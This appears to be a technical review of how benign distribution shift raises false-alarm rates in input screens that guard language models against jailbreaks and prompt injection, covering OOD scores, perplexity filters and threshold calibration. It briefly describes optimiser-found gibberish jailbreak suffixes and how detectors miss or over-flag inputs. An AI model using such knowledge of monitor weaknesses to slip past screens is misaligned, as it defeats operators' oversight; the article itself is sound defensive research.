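# Benign distribution shift as a source of false alarms in input-screening systems

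## How an input screen works and what a shift in benign traffic does to it

An input screen is a detector that scores text before an AI model acts on it, and blocks, reroutes or escalates the text if the score is too high. Companies that run large language models use these screens against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's training to refuse, and against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, document or tool output in the hope that the model will follow them. Most of the text that reaches a screen is benign, meaning that it has no harmful purpose and the screen's policy allows it. A false alarm is a benign input that the screen flags.

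The builders of a screen need examples of harmless text to distinguish it from harmful text. These examples, and any model of normal inputs derived from them, form the screen's baseline. Real traffic may differ from the baseline because people write in another language, paste in a long log file or raise a subject the examples don't cover. When benign inputs differ from the baseline in this way, with no change in anyone's intent, the difference is a benign distribution shift, and it can cause many false alarms.

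### From text to decision

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant why a login script rejects valid passwords. The screen turns the request into numbers and the numbers into a single score, say 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares the score with a fixed threshold, say 0.80. Since 0.31 is lower, the request goes on to the model. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a comparison of jailbreak detectors, write the rule in a form that fits nearly every screen:

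flag input x if s(x) > τ

Here s(x) is the score and τ (tau) is the threshold. Operators usually pick τ using a calibration set, which is a collection of benign examples. They count how many of these examples a given threshold would flag.

A screen can respond to a high score in ways other than blocking the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the screens for cyberattack requests that Google DeepMind has put into its Gemini models. The score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the hidden activations the language model already computes, so running it adds almost no computation. One version uses two thresholds. A request that scores at or below the lower threshold passes, a request at or above the upper one is flagged, and a full language model classifies anything in between. This combination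 missed fewer attacks than the larger model did alone, while sending it fewer than a tenth of the requests.

Anthropic's system is similar, except that it judges the model's reply along with the prompt, so it is more than an input screen. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran it on live traffic for a month from December 2025. Its first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole refused 0.05% of queries. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation, but the user is wrongly refused only if the final decision is also a false alarm.

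A block by a screen also differs from overrefusal, in which the AI model itself turns down a request it should answer. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, points out that a user can sometimes get round a model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas an input blocked by the screen never reaches the model.

### Two ways to build the score

One design uses out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which models normal inputs and flags inputs unlike those in the training data. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It uses three text encoders to turn each of about 40,000 harmless prompts, drawn from three public collections, into a point in a high-dimensional space. For a new prompt, the screen computes how its point sits among its nearest neighbours in the harmless collection. A statistical model fitted to harmless prompts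 then scores that position, giving higher scores to less probable positions. The design is attractive because it trains on no attacks, so it does not depend on anyone having seen a particular attack before.

Ganguly and colleagues put off-topic queries in the same class as attacks and toxic text. That may be what the operator of an assistant with one narrow job wants, but off-topic queries to a general assistant often just come from new customers. Their false-alarm rates go as low as 2.0% on one benchmark, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive text. However, the benign prompts in these tests were a held-out part of the same harmless corpus, so the rates are for familiar traffic.

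The other design is a classifier trained on both benign and harmful examples, which learns whatever separates the two groups. The Gemini probes and most commercial prompt-injection detectors use this design. An unusual input does not necessarily score high, because the classifier is not trained to detect unusualness. But it may have learned to rely on words or formats that often appear in attacks but are not harmful in themselves. It then flags benign inputs that contain them, which researchers call over-defense.

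A detector can have features of both designs. MTK, one of the detectors compared by Tehabsim and colleagues, holds 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts and computes how the two kinds interleave around a new prompt. This makes it resemble a classifier, but its last step is an anomaly detector, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that it responds more to departures from the usual benign pattern than to maliciousness.

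### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the screen flags. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks or harmful inputs that it flags. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags.

Suppose a screen receives 10,000 inputs, of which 9,900 are benign and 100 are attacks, and it flags 99 of the benign inputs and 80 of the attacks. The FPR is 1%, the detection rate is 80% and the flag rate is 1.79%. If the number of attacks triples to 300 while the total and the screen stay the same, the flag rate rises to 3.37% but the FPR stays at 1%. An operator who watches only the flag rate could therefore mistake a rise in attacks for a rise in false alarms, or the reverse. The proportion of attacks also considerably affects how likely a flagged input is to be an attack.

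The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate in this sense, the share of queries refused. If nearly all traffic is benign, the overall FPR cannot be much above 0.05%, but the FPR for a small group of users could be far higher. If a group sends one query in a thousand, half its queries could be refused and those refusals would make up only 0.05% of all queries.

### What can change in the traffic

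*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of some 130 publications, distinguishes changes in the distribution of inputs from changes in the rule that connects an input to its correct label. For a screen, the input is a text and the label is whether the policy allows it.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of OOD detectors for images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, for which the correct label is still "dog". Detectors often flag such pictures anyway. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled pictures to the normal set, most detectors became more than 10% worse at ranking truly OOD images above normal ones.

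Semantic shift brings in new kinds of content, such as a picture of a car given to an image classifier that sorts animals. The classifier should flag the car, because none of its labels fits. But if an input screen's baseline holds programming questions and a user asks about income tax, the question is new and also harmless. Flagging it would be a false alarm, although the OOD literature would count it as a correct detection. Low error rates in that literature therefore do not carry over to input screens, at least not without a check on harmless new content.

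In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from radiology, where after 2020 a doctor might label as COVID-19 a chest X-ray pattern that would earlier have counted as bacterial pneumonia. The equivalent for an input screen is a new policy. If an operator decides to allow a class of security questions that it used to block, a screen trained on the old policy will produce false alarms even though users are sending the same questions as before.

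The mix of traffic can also change without any new kind of input appearing. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a business that uses socio-economic facts to make predictions about its customers while their demographics slowly change. Every type of customer was there from the start, and only the proportions changed. The paper classifies this case as covariate drift, but it deserves separate treatment for screens because the arithmetic is simple.

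Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change over time in inputs, labels or both, while others use it only for a change in the rule. Benign distribution shift excludes concept drift in the narrower sense but includes the other three kinds of shift when the inputs are harmless.

### How a small group moves the total

A threshold normally sits far out in the upper tail of the benign scores, where few familiar inputs reach, so the FPR is sensitive to modest shifts in those scores. Suppose the scores of familiar benign inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If a new type of benign input scores one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, the threshold flags about 9% of it. If the new type scores 1.8 standard deviations higher, the threshold flags about 30%. The FPR can also fall. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector with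 a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged only 2.6% of those from real users of one chatbot.

The total then follows from a weighted sum. Treating traffic as a blend of sources in varying proportions is an established way to think about shift, and Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, built a statistical model on it. For false alarms the formula is:

overall FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + … + wₙ × FPRₙ

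Each w is the share of one type among all benign inputs, and the shares add up to 1. Say that 95% of benign traffic is familiar, with an FPR of 1%, and 5% is new, with an FPR of 30%:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 0.95% + 1.50% = 2.45%

In a batch of 10,000 benign inputs, the screen used to raise 100 false alarms and now raises 245. The new group sends 5% of the inputs but accounts for 150 of the false alarms, or about 61%. If its share of inputs grows to 10%, the overall FPR reaches 3.9% with no change in either group's FPR.

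Thirty percent is an illustrative figure, but a plausible one. In tests by Shire and Kim, a detector scored an F1 (a combined measure of the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that were correct) above 0.98 on held-out data from its own benchmark. It still flagged roughly a third of a set of benign prompts on security-related subjects, drawn from public sources. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms and warn against reading the result as a rate for live traffic. In the formula's terms, they measured the FPR for one difficult type of benign prompt but not that type's share of traffic.

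The overall FPR is an average, so it doesn't show how false alarms are distributed across types of traffic. An overall FPR of 2.45% might mean that all users get slightly more false alarms, or that one group gets many more and the rest see no change. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the FPR separately for each type of traffic.

### Launch mismatch and drift

In a launch mismatch, a screen's baseline differs from real use from the first day. Tehabsim and colleagues produced a clear case by setting detector thresholds to flag 5% of a set of curated instructions and then running the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts, depending on which of four language models it was applied to. The rate was higher because the curated instructions represented real prompts poorly, not because users had changed their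 habits.

Drift, by contrast, develops after launch, when traffic changes and a once-representative baseline becomes stale. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change. A chatbot's traffic could change in these ways when it launches in a new country, when a new habit spreads from user to user, or when exam season returns each year. Attackers change their methods too. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that in network security, legitimate behaviour and attack techniques evolve together and leave every detector out of date between updates.

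Most published studies of input screens measure launch mismatch, although nobody seems to have formally counted them. The usual method is to freeze a detector and test it on a different dataset. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, explicitly defines a shift as "a target distribution against which the frozen detector is measured". The benchmark by Shire and Kim also consists of fixed test sets and does not track changes over time.

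Such studies are still partly informative about drift. If a frozen screen flags 30% of some type of benign input, it will do so whether the inputs arrive on the first day or two years later. But a dataset swap can't measure the other half of the formula, the shares, or how fast they change. Measuring those requires following one deployed screen over time.

### Other reasons why false alarms rise

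A rise in false alarms does not prove that traffic has shifted, because the operator may have changed the filter. Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of Anthropic's system, which refused 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% of production traffic. The final increase, of more than a third, came with a new design that was also much cheaper to run and harder to break. These rates include correct flags as well as false alarms, and the traffic may have differed somewhat between measurements, so they give only a rough idea of how much a new filter alone can change the false-alarm rate.

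Operators can also make a screen cautious on purpose. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. An operator more worried about missed attacks could change the weights for the same probe and users, and accept more false alarms. But if the policy is to block every question on some subject, blocking a student's harmless question on it may be annoying, but it is not a false alarm by the definition used here.

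An operator can separate these causes by keeping a sample of old benign inputs and running it through the current screen. If the screen flags more of the old sample than it used to, the filter or its threshold has changed. If it flags the old sample at the same rate as before but flags a fresh benign sample at a higher rate, the traffic has changed.

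## Scores that measure unfamiliarity

A screen that uses out-of-distribution detection needs a score that grows as an input becomes less like the baseline. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores, most of them for image classifiers, and text screens mostly reuse the same few ideas. None of them measures intent, so a harmless input scores high whenever it differs from the baseline in a way the score measures. The choice of score therefore affects which harmless inputs are at risk of being flagged.

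In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input. Some papers use the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the results.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

Softmax confidence and energy both need a classifier that sorts inputs into known classes. Take one that sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and returns. For a message x it computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, which is higher the better the message fits that class. The softmax function converts the logits f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x) into shares that add up to 1:

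pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + exp(f₂(x)) + exp(f₃(x))]

The score is what the largest share leaves over:

s(x) = 1 − max pₖ(x)

Under this score, an input counts as normal if one class gets a much larger share than the others. A complaint about a late parcel might get a delivery share of 0.97 and so a score of 0.03. A message that asks about both a late parcel and a wrong invoice might score about 0.5 even though both subjects are familiar, because two classes split the share.

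Energy uses the same logits but keeps their overall size, which softmax cancels out:

E(x) = −log [exp(f₁(x)) + exp(f₂(x)) + exp(f₃(x))]

With only two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give a largest share of 0.993, and so do logits of 5 and 0. Their energies are about −10 and −5, so the second input counts as more unusual under the energy score. Logits of 10 and 10, which the message from the customer with two complaints might produce, give an energy of −10.7, which counts as normal. An input is normal under this score if the total evidence for the known classes is strong, even if it doesn't favour one of them. A message in a language missing from the training data would probably produce weak logits for every class and look unusual under both scores.

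### Distances from the baseline

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores instead use a network's internal features, a list of numbers z that represents the input as a point in a high-dimensional space.

For the Mahalanobis score, the builders compute the average position μₖ of each class in the baseline, and a covariance matrix C that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the closest class average, measured in units of the usual variation:

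s(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Normal then means close to the centre of some class, and a screen whose only class is harmless text has only one centre. Because of the division by C, a departure counts for more in a direction where the baseline varies little, so a narrow baseline makes harmless differences look large. For example, if every baseline message is in English, the features that depend on language hardly vary, and a French message can be many standard deviations from the centre even if its subject is ordinary.

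The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest example in the baseline:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A k-nearest-neighbor score treats an input as normal if at least k baseline examples lie near it, even if they are far from the rest of the baseline. This suits benign traffic that comes in separate clusters. Fifty French messages in a baseline of 40,000 would barely change the overall average, but with k set to 10 they could be enough to make other French messages normal. If the baseline has no French messages, neither this distance nor distance from the average helps.

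### How a shift raises the false-positive rate

Suppose a screen computes the Mahalanobis score from a single feature, which has a standard Gaussian distribution in the baseline. The screen flags any input whose feature value is more than 1.96 from zero. Each tail contains 2.5% of benign inputs, so the FPR is 5%.

Now let the benign inputs move up by δ standard deviations while the cutoff stays put. With Z standing for a standard Gaussian variable, the new rate is:

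FPR = P(Z > 1.96 − δ) + P(Z < −1.96 − δ)

For δ = 1 this is 16.9% + 0.2%, or about 17%. For δ = 2 the screen flags about 52% of harmless inputs. The FPR also rises, to about 33%, if the benign inputs keep their mean but double their standard deviation.

Small shifts also add up across features. In a screen that uses one feature, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the FPR only from 5% to about 8%. If 100 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, a Mahalanobis screen with a 5% FPR on the baseline will flag about half of the shifted inputs. Features in real networks are not independent, so the figure will differ, but shifts too small to notice in any one feature can still change the score substantially.

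Moving the cutoff out to about 2.65 would bring the FPR for inputs shifted by one standard deviation back to 5%. But if attacks have the same spread and centre on 3, it would also lower the detection rate from 85% to 64%.

### Tests that count changed inputs as normal

The usual OOD test takes its normal images from the same dataset as the training images and its OOD images from elsewhere. It contains no changed but valid inputs, so it can't measure false alarms on them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) adds these inputs to the normal set and calls the result a full-spectrum test.

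One of the three benchmarks uses a classifier trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. The normal test set contains 10,000 more digits from the same collection, 26,032 digits from photographs of house numbers, and 9,298 handwritten digits from a different collection. The images to flag include letters and pictures of clothing.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD image as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. In the usual test, softmax confidence scored 88.77% against letters and 99.44% against clothing. With the changed digits in the normal set, these figures fell to 32.54% and 39.71%. Guessing gives 50%, so a lower score means the detector usually ranked a valid digit as more unusual than a non-digit. A threshold that let through 95% of the digits also let through 99.97% of the letters, compared with 43.09% in the usual test. The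 fall is so steep partly because changed digits made up 78% of the normal set, a larger share than most operators would meet.

Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that detectors rely on style more than the usual tests show. They built a score using only the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer features, which capture contrast and texture but hardly any content. In the usual digit test, it scored 99.79% against letters, better than softmax, energy or Mahalanobis distance. A detector could therefore do very well on this test without using shape to tell digits from letters.

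One remedy, a score called SEM, subtracts the style part from a score based on all the features. It reached 96.74% against letters in the full-spectrum test, but in the usual test it scored 95.02% against clothing, lower than softmax. Style is sometimes a useful clue, so a detector that discards it to avoid false alarms can miss some inputs it should flag.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object. For OOD images that resemble the known classes, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.02% to 60.79% once changed pictures counted as normal. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training the classifier on artificially varied images also helped, and the best combination reached 69.66%. These methods reduced the losses, but none came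 close to removing them.

A full-spectrum result mixes the effects of new subjects and new styles, since the OOD images in most datasets differ from the training images in both. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate these effects in *ImageNet-OOD*. They selected 31,807 images from 637 new classes by hand, all from the collection that supplied the training images, so that the subjects were new but the style was nearly the same. They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC of the four scores described above for distinguishing the new classes from four kinds of images of known classes.

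| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

The nearest-neighbour score ranked a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of a new object in about three out of four pairs. Softmax, the oldest and simplest of the four scores, had the highest AUROC for every kind of changed picture, but its AUROC was still below 50% for renditions and sketches.

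Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that energy and two newer scores detected restyled images, such as cartoons, more readily than new classes, even when they compared groups of images at similar distances from the training set, as measured by a separate network. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still labelled an ostrich with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the photograph's energy score was more normal than those of 99% of the new-class images, but afterwards it was more normal than only 83.7%.

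They also ran detectors on networks with random, untrained weights, to which all images are equally unfamiliar. The detectors still rated blurred pictures as unusual and noisy ones as normal. This suggests that part of the response to style comes from the design of the network and the score, and would remain with a better baseline. The result also shows that a harmless change can lower a score as well as raise it.

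These are image studies from 2022 and 2023, and the sizes of the drops don't carry over to text. The weakness itself may well do so, because the distance formulas work on any list of features, and text features encode language and format along with subject. Ganguly and colleagues report low false-alarm rates for their text screen, but those rates are for familiar traffic, so they don't show whether the screen has this weakness.

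### Whether a valid but unfamiliar input should count as normal

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with the blurred dog or the cartoon ostrich. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should accept such images. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something new, they say, and rejecting it deprives users of an answer the classifier might have got right.

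The main difficulty with accepting every valid image is that the classifier will mislabel many of them. In their own results, the classifier labelled 76.18% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.35% when the changed images were included as well.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make the decision to reject an input depend on the classifier behind the detector. The detector should accept inputs that the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest. A cartoon ostrich is then normal for a robust classifier and out-of-distribution (OOD) for a weak one. The detector should also reject an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Accepting all changed images is correct only if the classifier labels every one of them correctly, and rejecting them all is correct only if it gets every one wrong.

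*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition some support. The researchers displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the lights on or off and with different camera settings. The photographs' OOD scores spread across the whole range between normal and OOD, and some photographs had lost the details needed to recognise anything, so any single label for the whole group would be wrong for many of them.

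In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to the model-specific definition. They want to detect the change itself, because a change in image noise may be the first sign that a sensor is failing. They object that the definition gives every model its own rejection criteria, even on the same data, and that it requires a robust trained model. Someone monitoring a camera may not have one.

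Whether an input screen has raised a false alarm depends partly on what counts as failure. Suppose a language model answers tax questions well in English but badly in Welsh. A screen that blocks the Welsh questions spares some users a bad answer, but its job is to stop attacks, and a poor answer to a harmless question is a quality problem. The block is therefore a false alarm unless the operator's policy excludes questions the model handles badly. If the policy does exclude them, a correct block can become a false alarm when the model improves, even if the traffic and the screen stay the same.

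The definition is also harder to apply to text. An image test comes with correct labels, but a request for advice or a short story has no single right answer to compare with the model's. A better security argument for caution is that a model's safety training may cover unfamiliar inputs less well, so that attacks among them succeed more often. That would justify sending unfamiliar inputs to a second, more thorough classifier, but not treating unfamiliarity as evidence of an attack.

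### Perplexity filters

Perplexity is a score made for text. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it became a popular defence in 2023, when researchers showed that an optimiser could find strings of near-gibberish that, added to a harmful request, made a model comply. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a text of t tokens (words or pieces of words) as:

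PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

The language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Under this score, text is normal if it is predictable to the model, and the baseline is in effect the model's training text.

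Some harmless text is hard for even an excellent model to predict. Code and web addresses contain names, paths and identifiers that the writer chose freely, and formulas and tables contain numbers that the preceding text doesn't determine. Other text, such as text in a rare language, is hard to predict because the model has seen too little of the language to predict even common phrases. Broader training should help with rare languages but not much with random identifiers. In *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of perplexity-based detectors for machine-written text, replacing one small model with the older, more English-centred GPT-2 raised the FPR by 6.1 percentage points, and performance suffered particularly on multilingual text.

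Short texts are at risk because their perplexity is averaged over few tokens, so one rare token can raise it sharply. If three tokens have a probability of 0.5 and a fourth has 0.001, the perplexity is about 9.5. In a 40-token text where every other token has a probability of 0.5, the same rare token gives a perplexity of only 2.3. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 136.60 to "This film is good" and 1044.97 to the same sentence with "goodd" at the end. A message such as "Hi" or "thanks" may have no perplexity, since there is no earlier token to predict it from.

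Specialist prose tends to score higher than general prose. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 20.1 for ordinary financial passages and 13.3 for passages from a general question-answering collection, with the same language model scoring both. The financial passages also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.9, so a cutoff that suits the general collection could flag many of them.

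Technical terms raise the perplexity of formal prose, while stock phrases in a contract lower it. A plain perplexity filter lets very predictable text through, but some detectors use a typicality score, which Viviers and colleagues describe as a test of whether the average surprise is close to its usual value. The formula suggests that such a score could flag a standard contract clause for being too predictable, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

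*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest measurement of false alarms. Jain and colleagues set the threshold of a perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger it. The filter caught nearly all the gibberish attacks. They then ran it on ordinary instructions from a public benchmark, using each of five language models in turn to compute perplexity. The filter flagged 6.3% of these harmless instructions on average, with a range of 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model. A second version, which checks the text in windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window's perplexity is too high, flagged 8.9% on average and 16.2% with the worst model.

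Jain and colleagues call losses on this scale "untenable" for a filter that discards the prompts it flags, and suggest passing those prompts to other defences instead. Their test used ordinary instructions, which the collection used to set the threshold didn't represent well enough.

Alon and Kamfonas looked at a wider range of benign text, about 175,000 prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of their machine-made attacks had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1000, but some benign prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases in conversations, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. The best single threshold was also about 1000, and it would flag the film review with the typing error.

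They don't give an FPR for each type of prompt. They report F2, a combined measure that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. For machine-made attacks, F2 was 87.0% with a threshold of 400 and 91.6% with a threshold of 1000. If the threshold of 400 caught nearly every attack, its F2 implies an FPR of roughly 1% on their mix of prompts. Two-thirds of the benign prompts came from one collection of instructions, and only 4% were messages that people had sent to a chatbot. With more chat messages, the overall FPR would probably be higher.

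More recent work adds few measured false-alarm rates. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a perplexity filter with a threshold set on benign emails, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics might cause many false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) still uses perplexity as a comparison, on 1,012 benign prompts with a controlled range of perplexities. Some of its results use an FPR of about 10%, but the researchers chose that rate by adjusting the threshold, so it doesn't estimate the rate users would experience.

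The filter's benefits are also narrow, since in the DeepMind tests it worked very well against gibberish but poorly against attacks in readable language. Alon and Kamfonas improved on the plain filter by training a small classifier on perplexity and length together, which raised F2 for machine-made attacks to 99.1%. Length helps because these attacks are long, while many of the benign prompts with the highest perplexity are very short. The classifier still missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. A harmless log file full of random identifiers is both long and high in perplexity, so the classifier could easily mistake it for an attack.

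## Thresholds calibrated on unrepresentative benign traffic

If the examples in a calibration set differ from real traffic, the screen can raise several times as many false alarms as the operator planned for, even when its score separates attacks from harmless text well.

### Setting the threshold

The operator first picks a false-positive budget α, the share of benign inputs they can accept flagging, say 5%. They then score a calibration set C and put the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile, the value that a share 1 − α of the scores don't exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as:

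τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

With 200 examples and a 5% budget, the threshold is about the 190th score in ascending order, so about ten scores lie above it.

A small correction allows an exact guarantee. With n examples, the operator uses the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For 200 examples and α = 5%, this is the 191st. If a new benign input is exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning every ordering of the 201 inputs is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201, leaving ties aside. The screen flags the input only if its score is among the ten highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/201, just under 5%.

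This is the conformal guarantee, which *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies to detectors of unusual inputs. It holds for any score distribution and any detector, even one whose scores are pure noise, but it requires the calibration inputs and new benign inputs to be exchangeable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this requirement, but not a calibration set of English instructions followed by a stream of French questions.

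The guarantee also covers only the overall FPR, so one group can have many false alarms even if the calibration set is perfectly representative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a method with a 10% error rate whose errors all fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population.

### How far the rate can stray by chance

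The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator normally has only one. If its highest scores happen to be a little low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the operator keeps it. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the realized FPR when exchangeability holds:

FPR ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

With 200 calibration examples and a 5% false-positive budget, the false-positive rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is about 5%, and 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 2.4% and 8.4%. With 1,000 examples, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%.

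An experiment on detecting watermarks in AI output shows a similar spread. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports results from 20 random 200/800 splits of the data, with a false-positive budget of 5%. The realized false-positive rate averaged 4.84% and ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

Strict false-positive budgets need more calibration examples, because few scores lie near the threshold. With 200 examples and a 1% budget, the 95% range for the FPR is about 0.1% to 2.8%, so it could easily be double the target. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is below 5% needs at least 59 examples, even with the threshold at the highest score among them. The minimum rises to 299 for 1% and to about 6,000 for 0.05%, which is the share of all queries that Anthropic's production system refuses.

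These calculations also help distinguish bad luck from a shift. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, describes a threshold with a 10% budget. The calibration set put its FPR below 8.92% with 95% confidence, but the FPR on the test data was 18.67%. If the two sets had been exchangeable, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.17%, so a mismatch between them is a much better explanation.

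### When the traffic is not exchangeable

A larger calibration set reduces sampling error but does not correct for a shift between the calibration data and live traffic. Using ten thousand unrepresentative examples makes the quantile estimate more precise, but the resulting threshold is still wrong for the traffic the system screens.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits how wrong the guarantee can be, using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, if the distance between the old and new benign score distributions is 0.10, a fixed threshold that flags 5% of old inputs flags at most 15% of new ones. Because the distance is between score distributions, traffic can change a lot without raising the FPR if the change doesn't affect the scores. The paper also points out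 that the direction of the error can't be known in advance without further assumptions.

An operator needs real traffic to estimate how far it differs from the calibration data, and could use the same traffic to recalibrate the threshold. Weighted and adaptive conformal methods relax the assumption that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, but they also need some information about how the data have changed.

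Harmless inputs can score differently enough across tasks to cause false alarms, even if the detector works on every task. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, using an acceptance rate that drops when a trigger is present. The average rate on harmless inputs was about 0.83 for maths problems but 0.68 for summarisation. Triggered inputs averaged far lower than either, so the rate was still a useful signal on both tasks. However, a cutoff fitted closely to the maths problems could flag many harmless summarisation inputs.

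### Tests with prompts from real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested launch mismatch with five detectors on four language models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with seven or eight billion parameters. They set each threshold using 200 curated instructions from the Dolly collection, then tested the detectors on 500 real, benign prompts from each of two collections of chatbot use, ToxicChat and WildChat.

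Four of the five detectors use signals from inside the language model:

- MTK follows how its reference prompts rank around a new prompt from layer to layer.
- The linear probe learns from the model's activations for the same reference prompts.
- GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure", computes how training on that pair would change the model's parameters, and compares the result with the pattern for known unsafe prompts.
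- HiddenDetect compares the model's hidden states with a direction associated with refusal.

The fifth detector is a windowed perplexity filter. The table gives the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged at its Dolly threshold.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
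| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's FPR was 2.3 to 5.4 times its budget. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%, but HiddenDetect on Llama-3 did so by only 0.2 percentage points, so the size of each excess is more informative than the count. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce a rate of up to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 ToxicChat rates are higher than that, and most combinations stayed above the limit after correction for the number of comparisons.

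Part of the reason is that Dolly supplied both the calibration set and 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe. No prompt appeared in both sets, but the calibration prompts still resemble the reference prompts and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the full explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference prompts and still flagged more than twice its budget on every model.

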